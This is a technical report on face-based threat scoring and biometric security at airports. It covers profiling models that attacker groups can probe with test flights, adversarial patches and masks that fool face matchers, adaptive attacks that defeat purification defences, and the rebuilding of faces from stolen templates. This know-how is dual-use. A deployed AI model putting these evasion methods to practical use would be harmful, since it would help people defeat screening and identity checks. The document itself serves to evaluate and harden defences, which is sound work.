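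Developers use whatever labels the authorities provide. A mugshot shows only that the police arrested somebody. Of Wu and Zhang's 730 criminals, 330 were wanted suspects, and Wu and Zhang now call it "a serious oversight" to have treated convictions as ground truth. Convictions may themselves depend on looks. Todorov, writing for Chicago Booth, notes that trustworthy-looking borrowers are more likely to get loans, and at lower interest rates. If judges and police officers react to faces as lenders do, a classifier trained on arrests and convictions could learn which faces they distrust.

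Wu and Zhang also argue in their reply that a positive result would mean little even if the error rates were right. They take a crime rate of 0.36%, a classifier that flags 89% of criminals, and a false alarm rate of 7%. The chance that a flagged man is a criminal is then

$$\frac{0.89 \times 0.0036}{0.89 \times 0.0036 + 0.07 \times 0.9964} \approx 4.4\%$$

Among a million men, the system would flag about 3,200 of the 3,600 criminals and nearly 70,000 men who are not criminals. This estimate assumes that the classifier catches 89% of criminals, but that figure appears to be its overall accuracy. It probably caught nearer 84%, which hardly changes the result. The false alarms are one reason the researchers oppose any practical use of their method. People who plan to attack an aircraft are far rarer than the criminals in this example, who make up one man in 278, so practically every alarm at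 an airport would be false.

An owner who is offered a face-based threat score can run two inexpensive tests. One is to score people from a source the supplier has never used, as Bowyer and colleagues did. The other is to photograph the same volunteers with tense and relaxed faces, in different clothes and with different cameras, and see how much the score changes.

Wu and Zhang tried a small version of the second test with four casual photos of each of ten students, and report that the results were consistent more than 83% of the time. But a classifier with a 7% false alarm rate would give photos of two different innocent men the same label 87% of the time, so the 83% figure is weak evidence that a person's score is stable. A tester should compare how much one person's score varies between photos with the distance from that person's usual score to the alarm level.

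### Sending someone who already scores low

A group can send a member whom the system doesn't flag, which is easier than altering anyone's face. If each member independently has an 89% chance of being flagged, a group of ten has a 69% chance of including at least one person who isn't. The group might be able to guess who that is by using a surrogate model trained on similar photos, without testing anyone at an airport.

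*Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) analysed this problem for the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which US airports had used since 1999. CAPS scored passengers on travel data such as ticket purchases, not on biometrics, but the argument applies to any system that scores people. The profile was secret, but passengers could tell when they had been flagged because they had to stand in a separate line, answer questions or watch a guard unpack a bag. Members of a group could therefore take flights carrying nothing illegal and note which of them were never flagged.

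Suppose the airport has enough staff to search 8% of passengers thoroughly. If it picks them at random, every attacker faces an 8% chance of being searched. If it instead searches the 6% with the highest scores and picks another 2% at random, an attacker known to score low faces only a 2% chance. Chakrabarti and Strauss assume that a thorough search finds a weapon 75% of the time and the basic screening 25% of the time.

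| Screening system | Chance of a thorough search | Chance of catching the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 8% | 29% |
| Mostly by score, against a known low scorer | 2% | 26% |
| Random selection, with basic screening that finds 40% of weapons | 8% | 42.8% |

Profiling loses only three percentage points, because few passengers get a thorough search under either system. Improving the basic screening gains nearly 14 points. The 75%, 25% and 40% figures are guesses, but the last row should do best whenever nearly everybody gets only the basic screening.

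Taking one flight without being flagged doesn't prove that someone has a low score, because CAPS compared each passenger with the others on the same plane. Chakrabarti and Strauss simulated 7,000 attacks for each of several score distributions. After four trips without a flag, the cell member chosen for the attack was less likely to be caught under CAPS than under random selection, and after six the score was useless. A more accurate profile made little difference to these numbers.

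A more accurate profile would increase the number of people an attacking group needs. In the most accurate profile simulated, attackers average 70 points and other passengers 20, with a standard deviation of 20 for both. Only about one attacker in six would then normally score below the cut-off, so a cell of three or four people might well have nobody to send. The simulation avoided this problem by letting the group recruit until it found someone who could score below the cut-off.

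### When a test trip discourages the attacker

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, reply that test trips can also bring bad news. In their model, the system rates an attacker as high-risk with probability *C*. High-risk passengers get a thorough search, as does a random share *r* of the rest. Basic screening stops an attack with probability *p*₁ and the thorough search with probability *p*₂. An attacker who goes ahead therefore succeeds with probability

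$$(1-C)(1-r)(1-p_1) + \big(C + (1-C)r\big)(1-p_2)$$

The first term covers attackers who get only the basic screening, and the second covers those who get the thorough search.

In this example, the system flags an attacker with probability *C* = 60%. Screening catches an unflagged attacker with probability *p*₁ = 20% and a flagged one with probability *p*₂ = 85%, and there are no random searches. A lone attacker who makes no test trip succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 41%. Now suppose the attacker takes a test trip first and will not attack with less than a 25% chance of success. If flagged, the attacker realises that the chance is only 15% and gives up. The overall chance of a successful attack is therefore 0.4 × 0.80 = 32%. The test trip lowers it by nine percentage points because some flagged attackers who give up would have got through the thorough search.

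That result depends on the attacker working alone and on the lowest chance of success the attacker will accept, which Martonosi and Barnett call the deterrence threshold. The table varies both and keeps their other numbers. Its last column assumes that the system rates the two members of a group independently and that the group sends one who was not flagged, if there is one.

| Lowest chance the attacker accepts | No test trip | Lone attacker, test trip first | Group of two, test trips first |
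|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 41% | 41% | 57% |
| 15–41% | 41% | 32% | 51% |
| 41–80% | 0% | 32% | 51% |
| Over 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Their example belongs to the second row. In the third row, the test trip has the opposite effect because a cautious attacker who would otherwise have stayed away learns that the way is clear. Elsewhere, Martonosi and Barnett guess that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 25% and 75%. With that guess applied here, test trips raise a lone attacker's average chance of success from 13% to 32%.

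Even in Martonosi and Barnett's own row, adding a second member undoes the benefit. With these screening rates, test trips help an undeterred group of two unless the system flags more than about 81% of its members. Martonosi and Barnett answer that members of a real group are unlikely to get independent ratings. If intelligence services know that the members are connected, a flag on one may mean a flag on all, which would leave the group no better off than a lone attacker.

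Chakrabarti and Strauss are right about a determined group with several unconnected members who get the same ratings on every trip and can see those ratings, while Martonosi and Barnett are right about a small or well-known group that gives up easily. Both arguments depend on the thorough search being much better than the basic one, since otherwise the score hardly matters. The hijackers of September 11, 2001 had also made trial flights. Airports selected nine of the 19 for extra scrutiny that day, six of them through the profiling system, but stopped none of the hijackers.

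### How to share out a limited number of searches

The choice so far has been between searching the highest scorers and searching at random. Press, in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, looks for the best rule in between. One person among *N* is dangerous, and the screeners know the exact probability *p*ᵢ that it is person *i*. If each check falls on person *i* with probability *q*ᵢ, the average number of checks before they reach the right person is

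$$\mu = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

This number is smallest when *q*ᵢ is proportional to the square root of *p*ᵢ, so someone nine times as likely as another person to be dangerous should get three times as many checks.

In a group of 100 people, one is dangerous, and ten people are each nine times as likely to be that person as any of the other 90. The dangerous person is therefore equally likely to be in either group. Checking everyone at the same rate takes 100 checks on average to find them. Checking people in proportion to their probabilities takes an average of 20 checks if the dangerous person is among the ten, but 180 if not, because screeners waste time repeatedly checking the same few innocent people. The overall average is still 100. Checking in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities takes an average of 40 checks if the person is among the ten and 120 if not,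 for an overall average of 80.

Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, found an error in a later version of the formula, which could produce a selection probability above one. His more serious objection is that Press minimises the time until screeners pick the dangerous person, but an airport gets only one chance to stop an attack. If the probabilities are right, screeners should therefore use all their searches on the most suspicious people. In Meng's example of 220 searches among 880 passengers, the attacker escapes a search 15% of the time under that rule, 34% under the square-root rule and 75% under uniform random selection.

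Meng notes that this calculation leaves out attackers who exploit the screening rule. A group that knows the rule and has an equally capable member at every level of suspicion will send the one screeners search least.

| Rule for choosing 220 of 880 passengers | Escape if the probabilities hold | Escape if the group chooses whom to send |
|---|---|---|
| The most suspicious 220 | 15% | 100% |
| Square-root rule | 34% | 87.5% |
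| Uniform random selection | 75% | 75% |

The order reverses against such a group, with a lottery doing best, the square-root rule second and strict profiling worst. Press had come to prefer the lottery by 2010, when UT Austin's *Racial Profiling to Limit Terror Attacks Is Fundamentally Flawed* quoted him as favoring uniform sampling because it is "robust against false assumptions" and deters attackers.

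Few groups have an equally capable member at every level, though. *The Paradox of Misaligned Profiling* (Holt, Kydd and colleagues, 2014) models a group whose members differ in how likely they are to carry out the attack once past the checkpoint. Purely random searches let such a group send its best people. Suppose one kind of member succeeds 80% of the time when not searched, another kind succeeds 40% of the time, and screeners can search only one kind each day. If they search each kind half the time, the group sends the more capable kind and succeeds 40% of the time. If they search the more capable kind two days out of three, the group succeeds 27% of the time whichever kind it sends.

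The group's best response is to send the less capable kind of attacker two times out of three. The screeners then seem to be searching the wrong people, but any other search plan would do worse. In an experiment by Holt and colleagues, paid volunteers playing the game broadly followed this pattern on both sides, and the screeners searched the most capable kind even more than the theory recommends.

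The abstract of *Passenger Profiling and Screening for Aviation Security* reports a similar conclusion from another model, in which the best profiling system does at least as well as no profiling, even when attackers game it. An owner who chooses the best settings can give an easily gamed score very little weight, whereas CAPS, as Chakrabarti and Strauss describe it, might use the score to assign three quarters of its thorough searches. Unequal search rates can therefore make sense against an adaptive group if they reflect what kinds of people could do the most harm and give everyone more than a negligible chance of being searched, but a score learned from what past attackers looked like meets neither condition.

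### Designing screening around a score that attackers can test

Random searches give even a known low scorer a minimum probability of being caught. That probability is *p*₁ + *r*(*p*₂ − *p*₁), where *r* is the share of passengers searched at random, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of catching an attacker without and with the extra search. With the detection rates that Chakrabarti and Strauss assume, raising *r* from 2% to 12% would raise that probability from 26% to 31%. The airport should make a new random selection for every trip, after passengers can no longer turn back. If it kept the same random list for months, or let people leave when they saw they had been picked, a group could avoid the random searches by trying again.

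Random searches also show whether the score works. UT Austin gives Press's example of police who decide that people named Patrick are more likely to drink and drive. They breathalyse more Patricks, find more drunk ones, and conclude that they should test even more. A threat model that learns from its own searches can mislead its owner in the same way, and an attacker who knows its training data would know which groups have rarely been searched. Results from randomly chosen passengers don't have this bias, but real attackers are so rare that the owner would have to test the score on volunteers carrying test items, or on lesser offences such as smuggling.

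Better basic screening usually gains more than a better score. When random searches are rare, the chance of stopping an attack in Martonosi and Barnett's model is approximately

$$Q = p_1 + C(p_2 - p_1)$$

They suggest *p*₁ = 20%, *p*₂ = 50% and *C* = 50% as rough guesses, which gives 35%. Raising this to 40% takes five more percentage points on *p*₁ if the thorough search improves by the same amount, or about 17 more points on *C* if only the score improves. Under their guess about deterrence, the increase to 40% would lower the overall chance of a successful attack from 52% to 42%, because some attackers would no longer try.

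In undercover tests in 2003, screeners at 15 US airports repeatedly missed weapons and explosives. Chakrabarti and Strauss want staff to ask every passenger questions that need a real answer, and they cite a customs officer who stopped Ahmed Ressam at a ferry port in 1999. Ressam's false papers had passed a background check, but the officer thought he seemed nervous, and a search of his car found explosives meant for Los Angeles airport. The account doesn't include how many other nervous drivers were searched at that port without officers finding anything. Software that scores nervousness would need the same tests as face-scoring software.

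Finally, passengers should not be able to see their score. Chakrabarti and Strauss suggest scanning flagged luggage more thoroughly below the concourse and building a second scanner into the metal detector that an officer could switch on discreetly. US boarding passes, however, carry the letters SSSS when the system has selected the passenger for extra screening.

Hiding the flag gives up the deterrent effect that Martonosi and Barnett describe, in which a flagged attacker becomes discouraged. In the table of deterrence thresholds, hiding it would be a mistake only against a lone attacker in the second row. Against the group of two, it helps in every row where an attack could happen. An owner can test how well the flag stays hidden by having ten volunteers make several trips each and guess which of them has the lowest score. If they guess right more often than by chance, the owner should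 report how often screening finds a test item on that person, because the average over all ten no longer measures the threat.

### Where the law permits threat scores

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling that person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The ban would almost certainly cover a classifier like Wu and Zhang's if anyone used it this way. It does not cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts.

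The EU AI Act classes most threat scoring at borders as "high-risk", which means it is legal but regulated. The class includes AI that public authorities use to assess the security risk of people entering the EU, lie detectors used in border control, and systems that infer emotions or intentions from a face or voice. The Act bans inferring emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Suppliers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for bias, provide for human oversight and guard against inputs designed to cause errors. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest, so a system's owner needs to check which date applies.

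The United States has no federal ban of this kind. Its Secure Flight programme, the successor to CAPS, selects passengers for extra screening partly by using a secret list of tens of thousands of names. Bowyer and colleagues reported in 2020 that some companies already used face-based, machine-learned personality profiles in the first round of hiring, and they expected employers worried about crime at work to ask for criminality scores next.

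## Choosing defences and testing them against an informed attacker

An owner can make the matcher and the liveness check harder to fool by retraining them, inspecting or cleaning the images they receive, giving attackers less information, or asking for more evidence of identity. The costs of these defences differ widely. Several that looked strong in ordinary tests failed against attackers who knew about them.

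### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer computes attacks against a model while training it and teaches the model to give the right answer anyway. The developer looks for weights *w* that solve

$$\min_{w}\ \operatorname{average}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ \ell\big(S_w(x + M\delta),\ y\big)\Big]$$

Here ℓ is the training loss and *y* is the person in photo *x*. As before, δ is the attacker's change and *M* marks where the attacker may make it. The inner step finds the most damaging change for the current weights, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the damage. The developer must choose *M* and the type of change in advance.

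DOA (defence against occlusion attacks) trains a model on photos partly covered by a patterned rectangle. For each photo, it looks for the position where a rectangle would most harm recognition, then computes a pattern to fill it. Earlier work had shown that DOA made a VGGFace system much more resistant to patterned glasses. Tong and colleagues used it to retrain all five of their closed-set systems, then attacked them with glasses, stickers and face masks.

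The retrained VGGFace system still identified more than 70% of the people wearing glasses or stickers. But patterned masks fooled four of the five retrained systems more than 70% of the time. On the fifth, FaceNet, DOA cut the masks' success rate from 100% to 24% but helped much less against glasses and stickers. An owner who had tested only VGGFace with glasses would have badly misjudged DOA.

Training corrects only the errors that the training attack exposes. A network can learn to ignore a small rectangle of noise by relying on the rest of the face, but this doesn't teach it to recognise somebody whose nose, mouth and chin are covered. That probably explains the four failures but not FaceNet's result, so the network's design evidently matters too.

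*StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence. It studies attacks that make a face in a photo look slightly older, or change its pose or lighting, until the matcher no longer recognises it. Training a matcher on tiny pixel changes altered its accuracy against the paper's own attack, BoundStyle, by only about one percentage point. The same training improved accuracy by up to 9.3 points against an earlier attack, DiffPrivate, apparently because DiffPrivate hides pixel noise among its visible edits.

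Their defence, StyleAT, trains the matcher on both BoundStyle's edits and pixel noise. The table shows how many genuine pairs a ResNet matcher still accepted when the attacker had its weights. It uses the second-strongest setting of each attack, because people also had trouble recognising the faces at the strongest setting.

| Photos and attack | No defence | DOA | StyleAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW, no attack | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
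| LFW, BoundStyle | 70.8% | 69.4% | 84.3% |
| LFW, DiffPrivate | 41.7% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| VGG-Face, BoundStyle | 59.6% | 55.8% | 65.4% |
| VGG-Face, DiffPrivate | 22.6% | 27.1% | 27.7% |

StyleAT was not trained on DiffPrivate, so its gains against that attack show some protection against an unfamiliar method. However, DOA gained about as much, and DiffPrivate still defeated StyleAT on nearly half the LFW pairs. The match threshold allowed a false match rate (FMR) of 1%, ten times Frontex's limit. A stricter threshold would make dodging easier.

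Training each matcher took four days on eight graphics processors, after about nine processor-days of preparation, and the team needed several runs to find good settings. A retrained matcher also produces different embeddings, so the owner has to recompute every stored template. StyleAT didn't lower accuracy on ordinary photos, but other adversarial training can. In *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025), DOA reduced an ArcFace matcher's accuracy from 88.9% to 79.6%.

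### Detecting and cleaning altered images

An owner can add a detector for altered images without retraining the matcher. Tremoço and colleagues describe the IJCB competition, where the three best entries in the detection part balanced missed attacks and false alarms differently. The last column assumes 10,000 honest travellers a day.

| Entry | Attacks missed | Clean photos flagged | Honest travellers flagged per day |
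|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab-0 | 0.19% | 3.5% | 347 |
| BioLab-1 | 0.16% | 17.0% | 1,698 |
| Team-Roma | 8.7% | 0.43% | 43 |

The two BioLab entries used the same network design with different training times and thresholds. Catching another three attacks in 10,000 meant about 1,350 more false alarms a day. Team-Roma's detector had an AUC of 0.99 overall but only 0.77 on the black grid.

Shapira and colleagues point out that even a perfect detector of edited photos doesn't establish who the person is. Some edits, such as beauty filters, are harmless, and rejecting every edited photo would turn away many genuine users.

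Cleaning is meant to remove the attack from an image while preserving the face. Blurring and JPEG compression discard fine detail, including some computed patterns. Diffusion purification adds random noise to obscure the pattern, then uses an image generator to remove the noise and rebuild a plausible picture. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, call existing versions "impractically slow". In face recognition, the generator may also fill in details typical of its training faces instead of this person's. Kilany and Mahfouz describe cleaning only the images that a detector has flagged, to avoid rejecting genuine users.

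Whether cleaning helps depends on the attack. Shapira and colleagues tested DiffPure, a well-known diffusion method, on attacks computed against an unprotected matcher. DiffPure raised accuracy by up to 36.6 points against DiffPrivate but lowered it by up to 6 points against BoundStyle. A face edited to look older contains little fine noise to remove, and DiffPure may move it further from the stored photo when it rebuilds the image.

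The other part of the competition was for matchers that resist attacks, and the winner simply blurred each image before comparison. It beat an entry that used adversarial training, but that entry did badly even on clean photos, so the result is weak evidence about which defence is better. An entry that used a restoration network resisted one of the computed dodging attacks better than the blur did.

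Other defences look for a suspicious patch and cover it. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) notes that researchers had tested earlier defences against physical attacks only on patches. A pattern that covers a whole surface has no separate patch for these defences to find. In tests reported in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, the patch-covering defence PatchZero kept a vehicle detector's average precision, a standard accuracy measure, at 81% against one patch attack. Against a camouflage texture, average precision was 29% with PatchZero and 28% with no defence.

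### Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

An adaptive test gives the tester full knowledge of the defence, including its code and weights, and asks for an attack designed to beat it. If a cleaning step *g* comes before the matcher, the tester computes the change through both together. For impersonation, this means solving

$$\min_{\delta}\ \operatorname{average}_{r}\ d\big(S(g_r(x + M\delta)),\ S(x_t^{*})\big)$$

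where *r* stands for any random choices that *g* makes. Averaging over *r* finds a change that works for most of those choices. Some steps, such as the rounding in JPEG compression, give no useful information about which way to adjust each pixel, so the tester replaces them with a smooth approximation during that calculation. Test reports call the averaging "expectation over transformation" (EOT) and the approximation "BPDA".

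*Keep It Real* (2025) observes that defences often look stronger than they are until somebody tests them against an attacker who knows about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests AI models that read altered web pages. With JPEG compression, their accuracy was 40% against attackers unaware of the compression and 8% against those who knew about it. *PurSAMERE* (2026) lists DiffPure's accuracy on small photographs of objects and animals as 92.5% without an attack and 42.2% under an adaptive one.

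*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* reports rates for attacks on face recognition in which a computed patch covers 8% of the image to impersonate someone. Each rate is based on about 100 pairs of people.

| Defence | What it does | Success of a standard attack | Success of the strongest adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% | 100% |
| JPEG compression | Discards fine detail | 99% | 100% |
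| LGS | Smooths areas with abrupt changes | 5% | 49% |
| SAC | Estimates the patch's outline and removes it | 6% | 68% |
| PatchZero | Finds the patch and blanks it out | 4% | 93% |

PatchZero went from being one of the best defences to giving almost no protection. Training its patch finder on computed patches instead of random noise didn't help, and the strongest attack then succeeded 99% of the time.

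Adversarial training also worked less well when the attacker knew the defence. On LFW images altered with DiffPrivate's strongest setting, one of Shapira and colleagues' matchers accepted 38% of genuine pairs without a defence. Adversarial training with StyleAT raised this to 89% when the attacker had prepared the images using the undefended matcher, but only to 50% when the attacker had the retrained matcher's weights.

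An owner should therefore ask for separate test results against an attacker who is unaware of the defence, one who knows the method but lacks the weights, and one who has full knowledge, including the weights. An outside attacker at an airport gate is probably closest to the second. The full-knowledge result shows how much protection would remain if the model file leaked.

A failed adaptive attack may only mean that the tester did poor work. In a sound test, the success rate should rise towards 100% as the tester allows larger changes to the image, and an attacker with the matcher's weights should do at least as well as one without them. In the dodging tests against PatchZero, a simple attack using the weights succeeded 7% of the time, while a stronger method succeeded 42% of the time using only a surrogate. Anyone with the weights could also use the stronger method, so 7% could not be the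 worst case. The strongest adaptive attack succeeded 90% of the time.

### Broader training data

When a developer fills gaps in the training data, attackers who use those gaps to predict errors lose some of their advantage. Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that this works for matchers. Liveness checks also improve with more varied training data. The new data should include several photos of each person, because adding many people with only a few images each lowered accuracy in an older experiment.

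The owner can check the benefit by measuring how often the system falsely matches strangers within the group that was rare in the old training set, before and after the change, with the overall FMR held fixed. Broader data probably does much less against computed patterns. The ArcFace systems in FACESEC started from models trained on the large MS-Celeb-1M collection, and attackers with full access still fooled them almost every time.

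### Limiting queries and hiding scores

An attacker who can query a system can improve an attack by trial and error. Kaznacheev and colleagues needed about 10,000 similarity scores to design their forehead pattern. If each account were limited to 100 comparisons a day, an attacker could collect that many scores in 100 days with one account, or in one day with 100 accounts.

The owner can also return only "match" or "no match". *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) notes that attackers can still search using decisions alone, but may need tens of thousands of queries. Rounding the scores or adding noise is a compromise. The noise should be the same each time someone submits the same pair of photos. Otherwise, an attacker can repeat the query and average the noise away.

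Kim and colleagues warn that hiding scores may conflict with European rules on explaining automated decisions. An owner might be able to log each score and disclose it on request, but should take legal advice first. Kim and colleagues also trained a prototype matcher from scratch to work at a stricter threshold, which cut their attack's success by more than 80%. When they raised the threshold on an existing matcher, it rejected too many genuine users.

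Another defence is to store past queries and check them for signs of an attack. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed looking for the long series of similar images that an attacker's search produces, and also introduced attacks that disguise such a series. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that Blacklight, a later system, cut the success rate of some attacks to 0%. According to *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), attackers then learned to make changes just large enough to avoid the similarity limit.

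Harmless users can also send similar images, such as successive frames from a security camera. Lee and colleagues therefore also check how the model's scores change over time. In an attack, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the scores follow a pattern that camera frames should lack. In their main comparison, their system caught all the attack sequences and wrongly flagged at most 6% of harmless ones. Earlier systems caught 97% of attacks and wrongly flagged 42% of harmless sequences. Even at 6%, a service with 10,000 honest customers would flag about 600 of them, so it should slow its answers to flagged customers or review their accounts before banning anyone.

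The attack that Kim and colleagues ran on Amazon's service is harder to spot because it compares each target with the same 100 prepared images instead of searching step by step. The attacker first needs scores for all of the nearly 5,000 pairs of those images, so a limit of 100 comparisons a day would delay the first attack by about 50 days. Query limits don't affect an attack prepared entirely on a surrogate.

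### Whether to keep the training data secret

Keeping the training data secret withholds information that can help an attacker. Lee and colleagues say that attacks transfer only if the surrogate model's training data closely resembles the target's. The face experiments support a weaker claim. Knowing the exact training set raised the success rate of dodging with wearables by fewer than four percentage points, though it seemed to matter more for master faces. The strongest argument for secrecy concerns the liveness check, because a list of the fakes used in training also shows an attacker which fakes are missing. Without that list, the attacker has to find out by trial, and risks arrest if the gate is staffed.

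But secrecy also hinders outside scrutiny. NIST, for instance, couldn't check whether training data explained the demographic differences it found. Buyers who don't know who was in a matcher's training set can't exclude those people from their tests. When Dai and colleagues removed the test subjects they had found in their matcher's training set, it rejected a far larger share of genuine users.

A matcher's training data may not stay secret either. Public face collections overlap heavily, and researchers have identified a matcher's training collection from its embeddings. After a leak, a supplier would have to retrain the matcher on different data, which is harder than changing a password.

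Keeping the defence itself secret has the same weakness if similar defences are public. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, 2026) designed attacks against one public cleaning method and tried them on others. The attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, although they changed no pixel by more than about 1.6% of its range. The tests used general images, and the same classifier followed every cleaning step, so the attacker already knew that part of the system. The result applies most directly to a supplier that puts a private cleaning step in front of a public matcher.

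On balance, a supplier has good reason not to publish the exact images or the list of fakes. It should show both to the buyer's evaluators in confidence, and publish which kinds of people and cameras the data covers. It should protect the model's weights more strictly, because in FACESEC's closed-set tests, attackers trying to avoid recognition gained far more from having the model than from knowing its training set. A security test should assume that the attacker knows the training data, even if the supplier has kept it secret.

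### Two matchers that make the same mistakes

An owner can run two matchers and open the gate only if both accept the traveller, which makes impersonation harder but rejects more genuine users. A watchlist system needs to raise an alarm if either matcher finds a match, so that someone trying to evade it has to fool both, but this produces more false alarms.

How much either rule helps depends on how often the matchers make the same mistakes. *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (2019) notes that errors are usually somewhat correlated, which makes combining models less useful. In the disguise competition described earlier, two other leading entries both missed about 87% of the genuine pairs that the best entry missed, a share that would have been tiny if the entries' errors had been independent.

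Suppose that two liveness checks each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, both miss the same attack 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Now suppose that both learned from the same public collections, which contain almost no examples of one kind of mask, and that this mask makes up a tenth of the test attacks. Each check misses 82% of these masks and 2% of everything else, so each still misses 10% overall. The share of attacks that both miss is

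$$0.1 \times 0.82^2 + 0.9 \times 0.02^2 \approx 6.8\%$$

| Situation | Each check misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10% | 1% |
| Shared gap in training, ordinary mix of attacks | 10% | 6.8% |
| Identical errors | 10% | 10% |
| Shared gap in training, attacker uses only the missing mask | 82% | 67% |

The last row is the relevant one for an informed attacker, because somebody who knows about the gap will bring that mask every time and get past both checks about two times in three. In general, if each check misses a share *p* of attacks and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). In the second row, ρ is 0.64.

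The owner can measure this by presenting the same 300 attacks to both checks and counting how many get past both. About 3 would do so if the checks' errors were independent, and about 20 would with the shared gap. The tester should also count these separately for each type of attack, because the average doesn't show the 67%.

Developers can combine several models and try to make them fail on different inputs. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, train models together so that an input change that raises one model's loss is less likely to raise the others'. This made attacks computed on surrogate models less successful. But an attacker who has all the models, or good copies, can compute one change against all of them at once.

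Switching at random between several defences may not help much. Wang and colleagues found that defences of the same type tend to be sensitive to the same changes, so one attack may work whichever defence the system picks. They also found that attacks can transfer well between adversarially trained models with different architectures. Matchers from two suppliers may therefore be fooled by the same attack, especially if both were trained on photos of celebrities from the web. It would probably be better to pair one of those matchers with one trained on volunteers whom the supplier photographed itself.

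### A second trait or factor

Adding a fingerprint check to a face matcher helps because the matcher's training photos don't reveal anyone's fingerprints. If the face and fingerprint matchers each have an FMR of 0.1% and make independent errors, a stranger passes both once in a million attempts. Requiring both also rejects more genuine people. If the face check rejects 1% of them and the fingerprint check rejects 3%, about 4% fail at least one, including many whose fingertips are worn from manual work.

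Some systems accept either trait, to help people who can't use one of them. A stranger can then try both, and passes about 0.2% of the time, twice as often as with one trait alone. An informed attacker would choose the weaker check, so the fallback for people who fail also needs testing, including any manual approval by staff.

A second factor, such as a card or PIN, doesn't depend on the body, and the owner can replace it after a theft. It helps only if the attacker doesn't already have it. The traveller with a borrowed passport has the document the gate requires, so a PIN known only to the passport's holder would add more protection than another card kept with the passport. If the holder is cooperating, they can share the PIN, so a fingerprint check would be better. Neither a card nor a PIN helps find someone trying to avoid a watchlist.

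### Supervised capture

Staff who watch people approach the camera can stop attacks that software misses, such as a phone held near the mouth or a sheet of glass in front of the face. They can also ask travellers to take off glasses, hats and masks. This removes the areas those items cover from *M* in the formulas for computing an attack, leaving the attacker with makeup, face paint and other things that staff may not notice. Supervision also makes it harder to tamper with the camera.

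Checks by staff take time and add to the wage bill, and they do little against a natural lookalike, because the pairs that a good matcher confuses often look alike to people too. Staff who can overrule the gate may even let in an impostor whom the matcher has rejected.

A camera can do part of this work by looking from several angles. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* describes a system that learns where to turn the camera next and how to combine the views. The strongest adaptive attack succeeded at impersonation 7% of the time and at dodging 14%, and accuracy without an attack stayed at 89%. Extra views alone were not enough, since an attack designed to work from several angles still achieved impersonation 77% of the time when the camera moved at random and the system simply combined the pictures.

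The face tests were simulations that used 3D heads reconstructed from celebrity photos and covered only 100 pairs of people. A real gate would also need room for the camera to move and travellers willing to stand still while it moves.

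## Replacing a biometric after it has been copied

An owner can replace a stolen card or PIN within days, but a person has only one face and ten fingers. The international standard ISO/IEC 24745, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), says that someone whose biometric has leaked can at most enrol another finger or eye, and that "the choices are usually limited".

In September 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) announced that thieves had taken the fingerprints of about 5.6 million people, up from an earlier count of 1.1 million (OPM, 2015). The additional prints were in archived records that nobody had checked before. OPM offered the victims identity theft and fraud protection, but they can't replace their fingerprints. Federal experts thought thieves could do little with the prints at the time, but warned that this could change as technology improved.

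### What the thief has taken

The remedy depends on what leaked.

| What leaked | What the thief has | What the owner can reissue |
|---|---|---|
| A public photo of the face | A picture that may match on any face system | Nothing biometric, only the card, passport or key used with it |
| A stolen template | Numbers that work with one matcher, and often enough information to rebuild a face | The template, if the system can make a different one from the same face |
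| A stolen raw image | The enrolled photo or a full print, usable against any matcher | Nothing for that face or finger, though another finger can replace it |

A passport chip stores the photo itself, so better template protection does not help at the airport gate. The agency can still cancel a stolen passport and issue a new one with the same face on it. This blocks the old document, but anyone who has copied the photo keeps that copy.

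### How a generator rebuilds a face from a template

A template looks harmless because it contains much less data than a picture. An ArcFace embedding has 512 numbers, while even a 128 by 128 pixel colour picture has 49,152. The embedding mostly describes the person's identity and leaves out much of the hair, lighting and background.

A thief can fill in the rest with an image generator. The thief runs many public photos through the matcher and trains a network *G* to turn each embedding back into its photo. Shen, Gan and Xia (2026), in *LBFTI*, did this with 70,000 photos from Flickr. Two parts of their training loss are

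$$\frac{1}{d}\left\|E(G(t)) - t\right\|^2 + \frac{1}{n}\left\|G(t) - x\right\|^2, \qquad t = E(x)$$

where *x* is a photo, *E* is the matcher, *t* is the template, and *d* and *n* are how many numbers the template and the photo contain. The first part makes the new face match the template, and the second makes it look like the photo. Given a stolen template, the generator adds whatever usually goes with such an embedding in its training photos. Knowing the distribution therefore helps the thief, though a rough idea of it may be enough, since this generator learned from Flickr photos and worked on photos of celebrities.

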